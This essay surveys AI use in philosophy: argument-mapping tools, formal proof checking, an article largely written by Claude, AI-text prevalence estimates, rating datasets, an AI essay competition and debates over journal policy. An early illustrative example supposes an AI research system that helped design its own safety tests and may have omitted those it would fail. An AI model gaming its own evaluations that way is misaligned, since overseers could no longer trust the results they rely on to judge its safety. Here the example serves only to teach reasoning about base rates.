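Pensatura divides the work on a question into many AI tasks, which involve looking up sources, developing arguments, examining objections and putting together an answer. It keeps the results so that later inquiries can use or challenge them. For now it covers only philosophical questions about AI research. It processes around 2 billion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and Clay expects it to process hundreds of billions a day by the end of March 2027.

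For each argument, Pensatura records the premises, the conclusion, and a "support claim" about how the premises together support the conclusion. One of Clay's examples is an AI company deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own tests. A simple argument on this question, invented here for illustration, might look like this:

- **Premise 1:** The system passed the safety tests.
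- **Premise 2:** An unsafe system would have a 70% chance of failing them.
- **Conclusion:** The system is probably safe.
- **Support claim:** If both premises are true, the conclusion is likely.

Someone could object to premise 2 because the system helped design the tests and may have left out the ones it would fail. Someone else could accept both premises but object to the support claim. Suppose 90 out of 100 such systems are unsafe. About 27 of those would pass, and so would the 10 safe ones if safe systems always pass. Most of the systems that pass would then be unsafe, even though both premises are true.

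Philosophers often leave the support claim unstated, so readers can't always tell which part of an argument an objection is meant to refute. Recording it separately makes this clear and helps later users see which conclusions lose support when a premise turns out to be false. When Pensatura interprets a philosopher's work, it keeps the source and any rival readings, and separates what the philosopher argued from later improvements.

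Some arguments can be translated into a formal language. Pensatura checks these with Lean, a program that mathematicians use to verify proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true or that the symbols mean what the original words meant.

An argument in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this leaves open. It is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

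Let q stand for "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline", and B(p) for "Aunt Dahlia believes p". The argument is then:

1. B(q)
2. For every p, if B(p), then p
3. Therefore, q

This argument is valid, and Lean would accept it. But Lean can't check whether Aunt Dahlia is always right. The philosophical dispute is about whether premise 2 is purely factual, and Lean can't settle that either. The premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, so it arguably already contains a moral claim.

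Translation can also hide a mistake. Someone might argue that people are responsible only for acts they could have avoided, and that nobody could have avoided anything if the past determines everything, so nobody is responsible in such a world. The proof is valid if the translator uses the same symbol for "could have avoided" throughout. But some philosophers would object that the phrase changes its meaning. In the claim about responsibility, it may mean that people would have acted differently if they had wanted to. In the claim about determinism, it means that they could have acted differently given exactly the same past. Lean would not detect this problem because it checks only the symbols.

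Formal tools are more useful in fields that already state their theories precisely. *AI for Philosophy* (Strohmaier, 2026) lists decision theory, formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence) and some metaphysics among the most promising areas. Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, expects AI agents to translate many published theories into formal language and search for counterexamples. A program can sometimes verify that a set of principles contradicts itself, but philosophers would still disagree about which principle to give up.

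Clay calls the Pensatura prototype more impressive than he imagined when he first tried GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. He also asks philosophers to help work out when philosophy that such systems produce should count as a success. Without an agreed standard, his impression is only weak evidence that Pensatura's answers are good.

### An article written mostly by Claude

The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has knowingly published an article that Claude mostly wrote. In an August 2026 Daily Nous post, *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, explained how he produced it. He says he worked like a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student. He says he supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the text, corrected some errors and approved the drafts,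 while Claude did the rest.

The journal lists Goldstein as the only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments. Its editor in chief described the publication as an experiment, and the journal soon banned AI-authored content, as Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

The article is evidence that a professional philosopher can use AI to write most of a publishable paper, but much weaker evidence about what Claude could do alone. Choosing a thesis worth defending is a large part of philosophical work, and someone without Goldstein's training might not have noticed the errors he corrected. Researchers also can't estimate a success rate from one published article without knowing how often similar attempts fail.

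### How much philosophers use AI

AI text is already fairly common in philosophy journals. Maximilian Noichl of Utrecht University estimates in a Daily Nous guest post, *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. His full sample contains 11,957 papers.

Noichl used MELD, a free AI detector that compares a text with patterns typical of human and AI writing. The user chooses how closely a paper must resemble AI writing to count as AI-assisted. Noichl set this threshold so that MELD wrongly flagged 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. MELD's developers report that, at that error rate, it catches 99.7% of the AI texts in their own test set.

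Both error rates affect the estimate. Let f be the share of human papers that the detector wrongly flags, and s the share of AI-assisted papers that it catches. If it flags 12% of all papers, the true share of AI-assisted papers is

(0.12 − f) / (s − f)

The first row below uses the two published error rates. The other rows show what would happen if the detector did worse on current philosophy papers.

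| Human papers wrongly flagged | AI-assisted papers caught | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 11% |
| 1% | 80% | 14% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 7% |

The detector might catch fewer papers if newer models write more like people, or if authors edit the text heavily. It might wrongly flag more papers if philosophers have picked up phrases from AI. Noichl acknowledges that the figure depends on the detector and the threshold. He suspects Pangram, a commercial detector, is somewhat more accurate than MELD, but using it would have cost about $5 per paper.

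The 12% also covers many kinds of AI use. Noichl counted any text that seemed to have been written by an AI or passed through one, and detectors still have trouble distinguishing editing and translation from full generation. An author who wrote a paper in Korean and had an AI translate it could be in the same group as one who gave an AI a title and submitted the paper it wrote.

AI use appears higher in some other fields. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, reports a working paper that found AI writing in 29% of the science and engineering dissertations filed in the United States in 2026, and none before 2023. That study relied mainly on abstracts, so the comparison is only rough.

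None of these figures shows whether AI makes philosophy better or worse. Journals accepted the papers in Noichl's sample, but they might also have accepted them if they had been written without AI help. Strohmaier says that journals also receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality, which a study of published work would mostly miss.

### How good the philosophy is

To measure quality, someone has to decide which philosophical work is good. Cooper and colleagues try to make this easier by rating arguments rather than conclusions. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is irrelevant if the utilitarian is only discussing a finite world.

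The dataset contains 951 critiques of short arguments on topics such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts rated each critique on several scales, including how important its target is to the argument, how well the criticism succeeds, and whether its claims are correct. Language models then rated the same critiques. One scoring method penalizes a model for ranking two critiques in the wrong order, and the penalty is larger when the experts' scores are further apart. If a human gave two critiques overall scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and the model ranked the second one higher, the penalty would be 0.6.

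The argument about Aunt Dahlia is in this dataset. According to one critique, it fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three human raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave it 0.9 for strength and a perfect score for correctness. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reached a conclusion without much thought.

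More generally capable models were also better at rating critiques, which gives some support to the idea that philosophical competence comes by default. However, the reasoning modes that had helped so much in mathematics and coding did not usually improve models' ratings. Since these results are from 2025, they probably understate what current models can do.

A model could score well on this dataset partly by recognizing style, because long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, while AI-written ones are disproportionately weak. One person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques. More fundamentally, a model that understood an argument better than the raters would lose points for disagreeing with them. The dataset can therefore help test the first step of the escalating ladder, where humans grade AIs, but not the later steps, where AIs are supposed to surpass their human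 judges.

Philosophers' opinions of AI depend on how researchers ask for them. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers, who did not find language models useful, partly because the models lacked memory, beliefs and consistency. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students each year from 2023 to 2025, and also had them rate philosophical answers without knowing who or what had written them. In the interviews, the participants at first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and later argued that it could not really do philosophy because it lacks understanding, a body and responsibility for what it says. Yet in the blind ratings, they credited AI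 answers with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers.

The researchers think the participants failed to update their expectations as AI improved. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, suggests that some may have defensively changed their standards, but also takes seriously the researchers' more generous reading, that the study led participants to think harder about what philosophy is. The blind ratings and the interviews may not conflict, because someone can find an answer original and still deny that whatever produced it understands the question. The blind ratings are better evidence of the text's quality, because the interviews also reflect what participants believe about machines. But 16 people are too few to show how philosophers in general would rate AI answers.

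According to Strohmaier, as of October 2026 there was no well-documented case of an AI solving a philosophical problem. In mathematics, by contrast, AI has disproved a long-standing conjecture in discrete geometry. This is partly because the subjects differ, since human philosophers have also settled few of their major debates and might not agree that an AI had solved one.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

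Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore are running a larger test, the first AI Philosophy Competition, with funding from Forethought. Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to generate most of the text, although people could give some guidance, and entrants had to include a report on how they produced each essay. The deadline was 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

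The judges include David Chalmers, known for work on consciousness, and Hilary Greaves, who works on ethics and decision theory. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can award another $5,000 for creative methods.

The competition could show how good AI-generated essays can be when people try hard to get good ones. It will provide weaker evidence of what AI usually produces, because entrants could discard weak drafts. If entrants describe their own role accurately, the methodology reports should help readers separate the AI's contribution from the human's, which is difficult in Goldstein's case.

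The choice of judges may also affect the result. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, calls the panel good but notes that it leans towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. A strong result in those areas would not show that AI is equally good at interpreting Hegel, for example.

Autonomous AI agents could enter the competition, but only with a human "custodian" who provided a name and email address. An agent called Clips complained to Daily Nous that it had written an essay but could not find a custodian. It argued that the competition would test only what AI does when a human vouches for it. Weinberg (2026) published the exchange in *A Request from an AI* but wondered whether it was a prank. The rule affects which agents could take part, but it need not affect the quality of the philosophy, because the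 custodian does not have to contribute to the essay.

One commenter on the announcement asked whether the winning methods would only fix weaknesses that AI companies will soon remove anyway, or would still improve AI philosophy in five years. The commenter hoped the improvements would last but predicted that they wouldn't.

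## Whether philosophers should use and shape these tools

Some philosophers think their profession has a duty to help build AI for philosophy, and others want nothing to do with it. Clay and Ontiveros, the philosophers behind Pensatura, make the best-known argument for this duty in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* (2023).

Clay and Ontiveros ask readers to imagine that every book, article and notebook has vanished. Philosophy would suffer badly, because writing lets philosophers learn from people they never meet and work with more than they can remember. They expect AI to help philosophy about as much as writing did. They have in mind tools for search and summaries, tools that show which positions support or undermine others, and tools that answer as a particular philosopher would.

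Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers with such tools would be much better at finding literature, noticing errors, and thinking of questions and arguments.
2. Philosophers who are better at these tasks are more likely to reach true beliefs about philosophical questions, or at least to get closer to them.
3. Philosophy progresses when philosophers do this.
4. Useful tools will probably exist within a decade, but they will be much less useful if philosophers don't help develop them.
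5. Philosophers should put effort into a method in proportion to the progress they can make with it.

Clay and Ontiveros conclude that philosophers should put significant effort into developing these tools and theorizing about them now, and should use them as soon as they are available. The obligation is prima facie, meaning other duties can outweigh it. It also falls on the profession as a whole, so once enough philosophers do this work, the rest need not.

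Step 2 is nearly true by definition, because Clay and Ontiveros understand an error in reasoning largely as something that leads to false beliefs. Step 1 is harder to establish, because it requires showing that the tools detect real errors. A philosopher who trusted Claude Opus 4's rating in the Aunt Dahlia case would have ended up further from the truth.

Clay and Ontiveros also hope that AI will help philosophers agree. They treat agreement as a sign of truth if people agree for the right reasons and share no serious bias. But if most philosophers consult the same few models, the models could give them all the same bias.

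How strong the obligation to help build these tools is depends on how much philosophers add. If, to use invented numbers, philosophy would make 10 units of progress with tools that companies build alone and 14 with tools that philosophers help build, the case for helping rests on the extra 4. General chatbots have improved enormously without much help from philosophers, which suggests that the difference is small. But philosophers designed the reference checks in PhilLit and the support claims in Pensatura.

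The argument also depends on net value, and Clay and Ontiveros accept that philosophers do harm when they spread falsehoods. If AI made bad arguments more persuasive, that would count against using it. So the argument supports testing these tools more clearly than it supports adopting them quickly. Goldstein, who published the article that Claude mostly wrote, goes further, saying researchers have a duty to use all available resources to produce the best work they can. Such a duty would bind each philosopher, which the argument from progress does not establish.

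### Who would pay, and for which questions

Strohmaier expects philosophy to become capital-intensive, with AI systems driving much of the research, and he welcomes this. His reason is that philosophical questions depend on one another across fields. A question in metaphysics may depend on what a word means, how people can know something, or what physicists have found. AI agents could follow many more of these connections than a person can, and spending more money on running them would let them try more counterexamples and combinations of views. Even where no definite answer is possible, Strohmaier thinks they could help establish which positions are coherent.

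More computing helps only if someone can pick out the results that matter. Strohmaier himself says current models tend to dwell on minor technical points. Ten thousand minor counterexamples might take more of philosophers' time than they are worth.

The bills could also be large. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, Pensatura's 2 billion tokens a day would cost about $730,000 a year. At 200 billion tokens a day, the cost would be $73 million a year, which no philosophy department could afford. The money would probably have to come from AI companies, governments or large foundations, and they would influence which questions get attention.

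An AI company has a financial interest in the debate over whether its systems can suffer, because if they can, that might restrict what it can do with them. The company could publish every argument its agents found and still bias the debate by paying for a longer search for objections to one answer than to the other. Philosophers could reduce this risk by asking funders to disclose how much computing they paid for on each side, or by seeking public money that independent panels allocate.

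### Whether philosophy aims at truths

Dan Kaufman, a retired philosopher, thinks that philosophers who are enthusiastic about AI misunderstand their own subject. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (August 2026), he responds to colleagues who say that the source of an important truth doesn't matter, just as nobody would care who discovered a cure for cancer. Goldstein takes a view similar to theirs, and Linacre quotes him in *Philosophically speaking* (2026) as saying that his goal is "to discover new, important truths".

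Kaufman replies that philosophers have disagreed about every significant subject for thousands of years, and that theories keep coming back after critics have supposedly refuted them. He therefore doesn't expect philosophy to accumulate truths. He thinks it is more like literature, in which the author's voice and outlook matter, and that it is also a conversation between people. He doubts that software which cannot feel or care about anything can help a philosopher understand beauty or obligation.

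In the discussion under Kaufman's post, David Wallace answered that philosophy seems to settle nothing only because settled questions are no longer counted as philosophy. Philosophers once asked whether matter is made of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning, and these questions now belong to the sciences. Wallace also suggested that there has been some moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery. Kaufman doubted that philosophers deserve credit for that, and warned that a moral consensus can reverse.

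Wallace's scientific examples are strong evidence against the claim that philosophical questions never get answered. But people settled the questions in his examples largely by finding ways to test them. The examples therefore suggest that AI could help make some philosophical questions verifiable, but they give less reason for optimism about questions that will stay unverifiable.

Another commenter, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, argued that philosophy produces results even if it never establishes which theory is true. One example is Hilary Putnam's objection to behaviorism, which is roughly the view that being in pain is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Putnam imagined "super-Spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Philosophers still disagree about the mind, but they know that a behaviorist has to deal with this case. Jimenez-Cordero thinks AI will be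 very good at finding such results, because much of the work is trying objections and variations until one succeeds.

Another commenter called these results small truths, for example that one view has an unexpected consequence or is incompatible with another. The commenter thought philosophy is only a good game, like chess, if philosophers can't discover such truths. If they can, a capable AI should be able to help. This seems a better case for AI than the promise of answers to the biggest questions, because people can check many small truths by following the argument. Clay and Ontiveros can accept it too, since they count intermediate steps as progress.

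But even if philosophy aims at truths, philosophers may have reason to find them without AI. A commenter named Mitchell-Yellin argued that understanding something through one's own work or work with others may be valuable in itself, and that this value may outweigh the time AI saves. An author could therefore have a good reason to avoid AI even if readers have no reason to care how the author wrote the text. Journals have begun to take a related view. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* policy (BJPS 2026) describes philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding and not merely at truths.

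This is a good reason for people to keep doing philosophy themselves, but it does not apply to every use of philosophy. If a government has to decide whether to protect insects, the personal growth of its advisers matters much less than whether the advice is right. AI systems would also still face philosophical questions if philosophers refused to use them. Kaufman's objection is therefore stronger against having AI write philosophy papers than against trying to make AI reason well.

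### Authorship as evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, gives a reason to care about authorship even if only truth matters. Readers cannot examine every argument carefully, so they need some evidence about which ones are likely to be good. He therefore thinks they should treat an expert's authorship as evidence that a text deserves attention, according to Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*.

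Schwitzgebel believes that experts currently think better than language models, and that experts' choice of words reflects distinctions they may not notice they are making. An expert's approval of an AI's draft does not provide the same evidence of those distinctions, because it is easy to accept an approximate word that one would not have chosen. One commenter reported a similar problem as a reader, and no longer assumed that a hard-to-follow passage by Claude had a coherent thought behind it worth the struggle.

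Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it, so authorship matters only because readers have limited time and knowledge. He wants journals to reject papers that AI wrote, but says he is not calling for a blanket rejection of language models in philosophical writing.

Dale Miller objected that publication in a leading journal is already such strong evidence of a paper's quality that the author's identity adds little. Another commenter replied that published papers still vary a great deal, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than any reviewer.

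How much it helps to know whether a human or an AI wrote a published paper depends on how well journals filter out bad papers. Suppose that 30% of papers by human experts and 10% of papers by AI are worth reading, and that reviewers accept half of the good papers in each group. The table shows what happens if they also accept some of the bad ones. All the numbers are invented.

| What the reader knows | Human paper worth reading | AI paper worth reading |
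|---|---|---|
| Only who wrote it | 30% | 10% |
| A journal that accepts 10% of bad papers published it | 68% | 36% |
| A journal that accepts 0.5% of bad papers published it | 98% | 92% |

Miller is roughly right about the strict journal, but authorship is still very informative for the lenient one. The gap would also shrink if AI papers improved.

Many journals already ignore some evidence of this kind. A famous philosopher's name is evidence that a paper is good, but these journals hide authors' names so that reviewers judge the work itself. Schwitzgebel's argument gives readers a reason to prefer human work, but journals need a further reason to consider whether a human wrote a paper when they decide what to publish. One possible reason is that reviewers have too little time to read everything.

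Eli Alshanetsky agreed that an expert's choice of words has value but doubted that journals could require human authorship. Editors can trace plagiarism to a source, but they have no public method for verifying that a person wrote a text. They would have to rely on pledges and on their own sense of what sounds human. He worried that this would favor authors whom editors already trust, and so make anonymous review impossible.

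### Journals, careers and responsibility

Reviewers' time is already under pressure. Schuklenk, who has edited *Bioethics* for 25 years, reports in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) that submissions to academic journals are rising exponentially because AI has made drafting much faster.

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, propose a way for journals to accept AI papers without being overwhelmed. A human sponsor would check the paper and its references, submit it openly as AI work and vouch for its quality. Reviewers would then treat it like any other paper. Journals would also limit the number of AI papers, for example by reviewing only so many a year, requiring three sponsors for each, or barring sponsors from submitting their own work to the same journal for a year, which would give them a strong reason to be selective.

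Eva and colleagues argue mainly that journals exist to spread excellent philosophy. Suppose Bob writes an excellent paper in his sleep and tells the journal so. They think the editors should still publish it, because the strange way he wrote it does not make it less excellent. They apply the same reasoning to AI, assuming it can write original and excellent papers.

*Philosophy & Public Affairs* rejected this view of journals when it prohibited AI-authored content after Goldstein's experiment. In a statement published by Daily Nous, its associate editor Seth Lazar said that journals spread new knowledge but also identify and credential talented researchers. He argued that there are many other ways to share knowledge but few ways to credential researchers.

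Eva and colleagues anticipate this concern. They think a hiring committee misled by Bob's sleepwriting is the committee's problem. They argue that editors do not ask whether accepting a paper will help its author's career, so they should not ask this about AI papers either. But ignoring one author's career when judging a paper is different from ignoring how a general rule affects everyone's careers. If committees could no longer learn anything from publications, they might rely more on the prestige of a candidate's university.

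The two positions are easier to reconcile if journals label AI papers clearly. Committees could then disregard those papers, or count them as evidence of skill in using AI, and readers would still get the philosophy. But neither labels nor a ban would work if authors conceal what AI did. Many authors seem to use AI. Noichl estimated on Daily Nous that 12% of recent papers involved some AI help, although some of that help was harmless editing.

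Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, explains why authors might not be open about using AI. Journals require disclosure, but reviewers who read it may dismiss the paper as "AI slop". The disclosure also stays with the paper permanently, so authors have the most to lose when the work is important to their careers. An author who developed an argument in long exchanges with a chatbot and then rewrote the text might sincerely describe the AI's part as preliminary. Readers therefore learn least about AI use in the most important papers.

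Loi mainly analyzes incentives and does not measure how many authors conceal their AI use. But a commenter on the Daily Nous post cited a study in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed AI assistance, which is consistent with Loi's argument.

Loi proposes a separate venue, or a separate track in an existing journal, where authors have to publish their prompts and a record of their changes. A reviewer would test whether the prompts contain enough of the argument to reproduce it. Publications there would not count towards hiring or promotion, so that authors have no incentive to hide AI use. This would also give them less reason to submit, and Loi recognizes that such a venue might be marginalized. Loi wrote the article with substantial AI help and documented the process as a demonstration.

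Journals also need someone to answer for mistakes. The policy described in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* excludes AI authors because AI cannot take responsibility. Under this policy, authors who present AI text or an AI-generated list of objections as their own commit plagiarism, but they can use such material if they disclose it. A sponsor would satisfy the demand for a responsible person, but a name is not always enough. According to Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026), the retracted article came from someone who gave a Yahoo email address and claimed an academic affiliation. Journals would need to know who the sponsor is and be able to penalize careless sponsorship.

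BJPS chose a restrictive policy because it considers too much restriction less risky than too little while philosophers still disagree. This is reasonable for a single journal, because authors can publish elsewhere and the editors can relax the policy later. The case would be weaker if every journal did the same, because nobody would learn how well openly labelled AI papers work. The policy will also be difficult to enforce, because BJPS protects confidentiality by forbidding referees and editors to share manuscripts with AI, including the detector Pangram.

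### What philosophers could do now

Philosophers who accept some version of the case for AI can start with tests. The dataset of conceptual arguments would be better if more philosophers graded the critiques, including people from rival schools. Graders could judge a mixture of human and AI objections without knowing who wrote them, and explain their scores. If they disagree, developers should record the disagreement rather than average the scores, which could teach an AI that a disputed view is a compromise between two schools.

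Clay and Ontiveros also suggest a system that works somewhat like a journal. Philosophers would submit premises and rules of inference, and other philosophers would review them before the system stored them and reasoned from them. Reviewers would see exactly what they were approving, but they would still have to decide which premises are plausible.

Philosophers can also explain neglected problems to the people who decide how companies deploy AI, which Dai considers almost as valuable as solving the problems. A company leader who doesn't care that metaphilosophy is unsolved might care about a demonstration in which an AI adviser recommends opposite policies on animal welfare depending on the wording of the question. Philosophers can construct such demonstrations and explain why a higher score on a coding test would not fix the problems they reveal.

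Some philosophers could help shape these tools from inside AI companies. In *Philosophy Now*'s August/September 2026 news column, Steinbauer (2026) reports growing demand for philosophers at technology companies that want expertise in ethics, reasoning and AI safety. The column adds that American philosophy graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.1% in 2024, against 7% for computer science graduates, but the philosophy figure covers all occupations and so shows little about jobs in AI. Philosophers inside a company can influence what it trains its models to do, but they may find it harder to criticize their employer. The profession therefore also needs independent experts to examine the same systems.

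Lazar thinks philosophers are not involved enough in debates about AI, partly because those who work on AI have often worked alone. *New* (Weinberg 2026) announces a yearly volume and conference that Lazar and others have founded in response. The conference will be in Washington, where Lazar expects much of the future of AI to be decided.

The profession also has to agree on norms, and current rules differ widely. *Albany Philosophy's AI Policy* (Weinberg 2026) describes a department that forbids students to use AI to write any part of a thesis or compile its bibliography, but lets them use it for small edits to sentences. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg 2026) reports that the foundation will offer a one-time philosophy of mind essay prize that permits AI use, alongside its traditional prize. Entrants have to remove any sign of whether AI helped them, so the judges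 won't have the evidence that Schwitzgebel values.

Philosophers can set different rules on AI for theses, journals and prizes, because these serve different purposes. A thesis should show what a student can do, while a prize can reward the best essay however the author produced it. But authors need to know what each institution counts as AI assistance and what will happen if they disclose it. The Albany department will revisit its policy next year, and others could do the same, since rules that suit the models of 2026 may soon be out of date.
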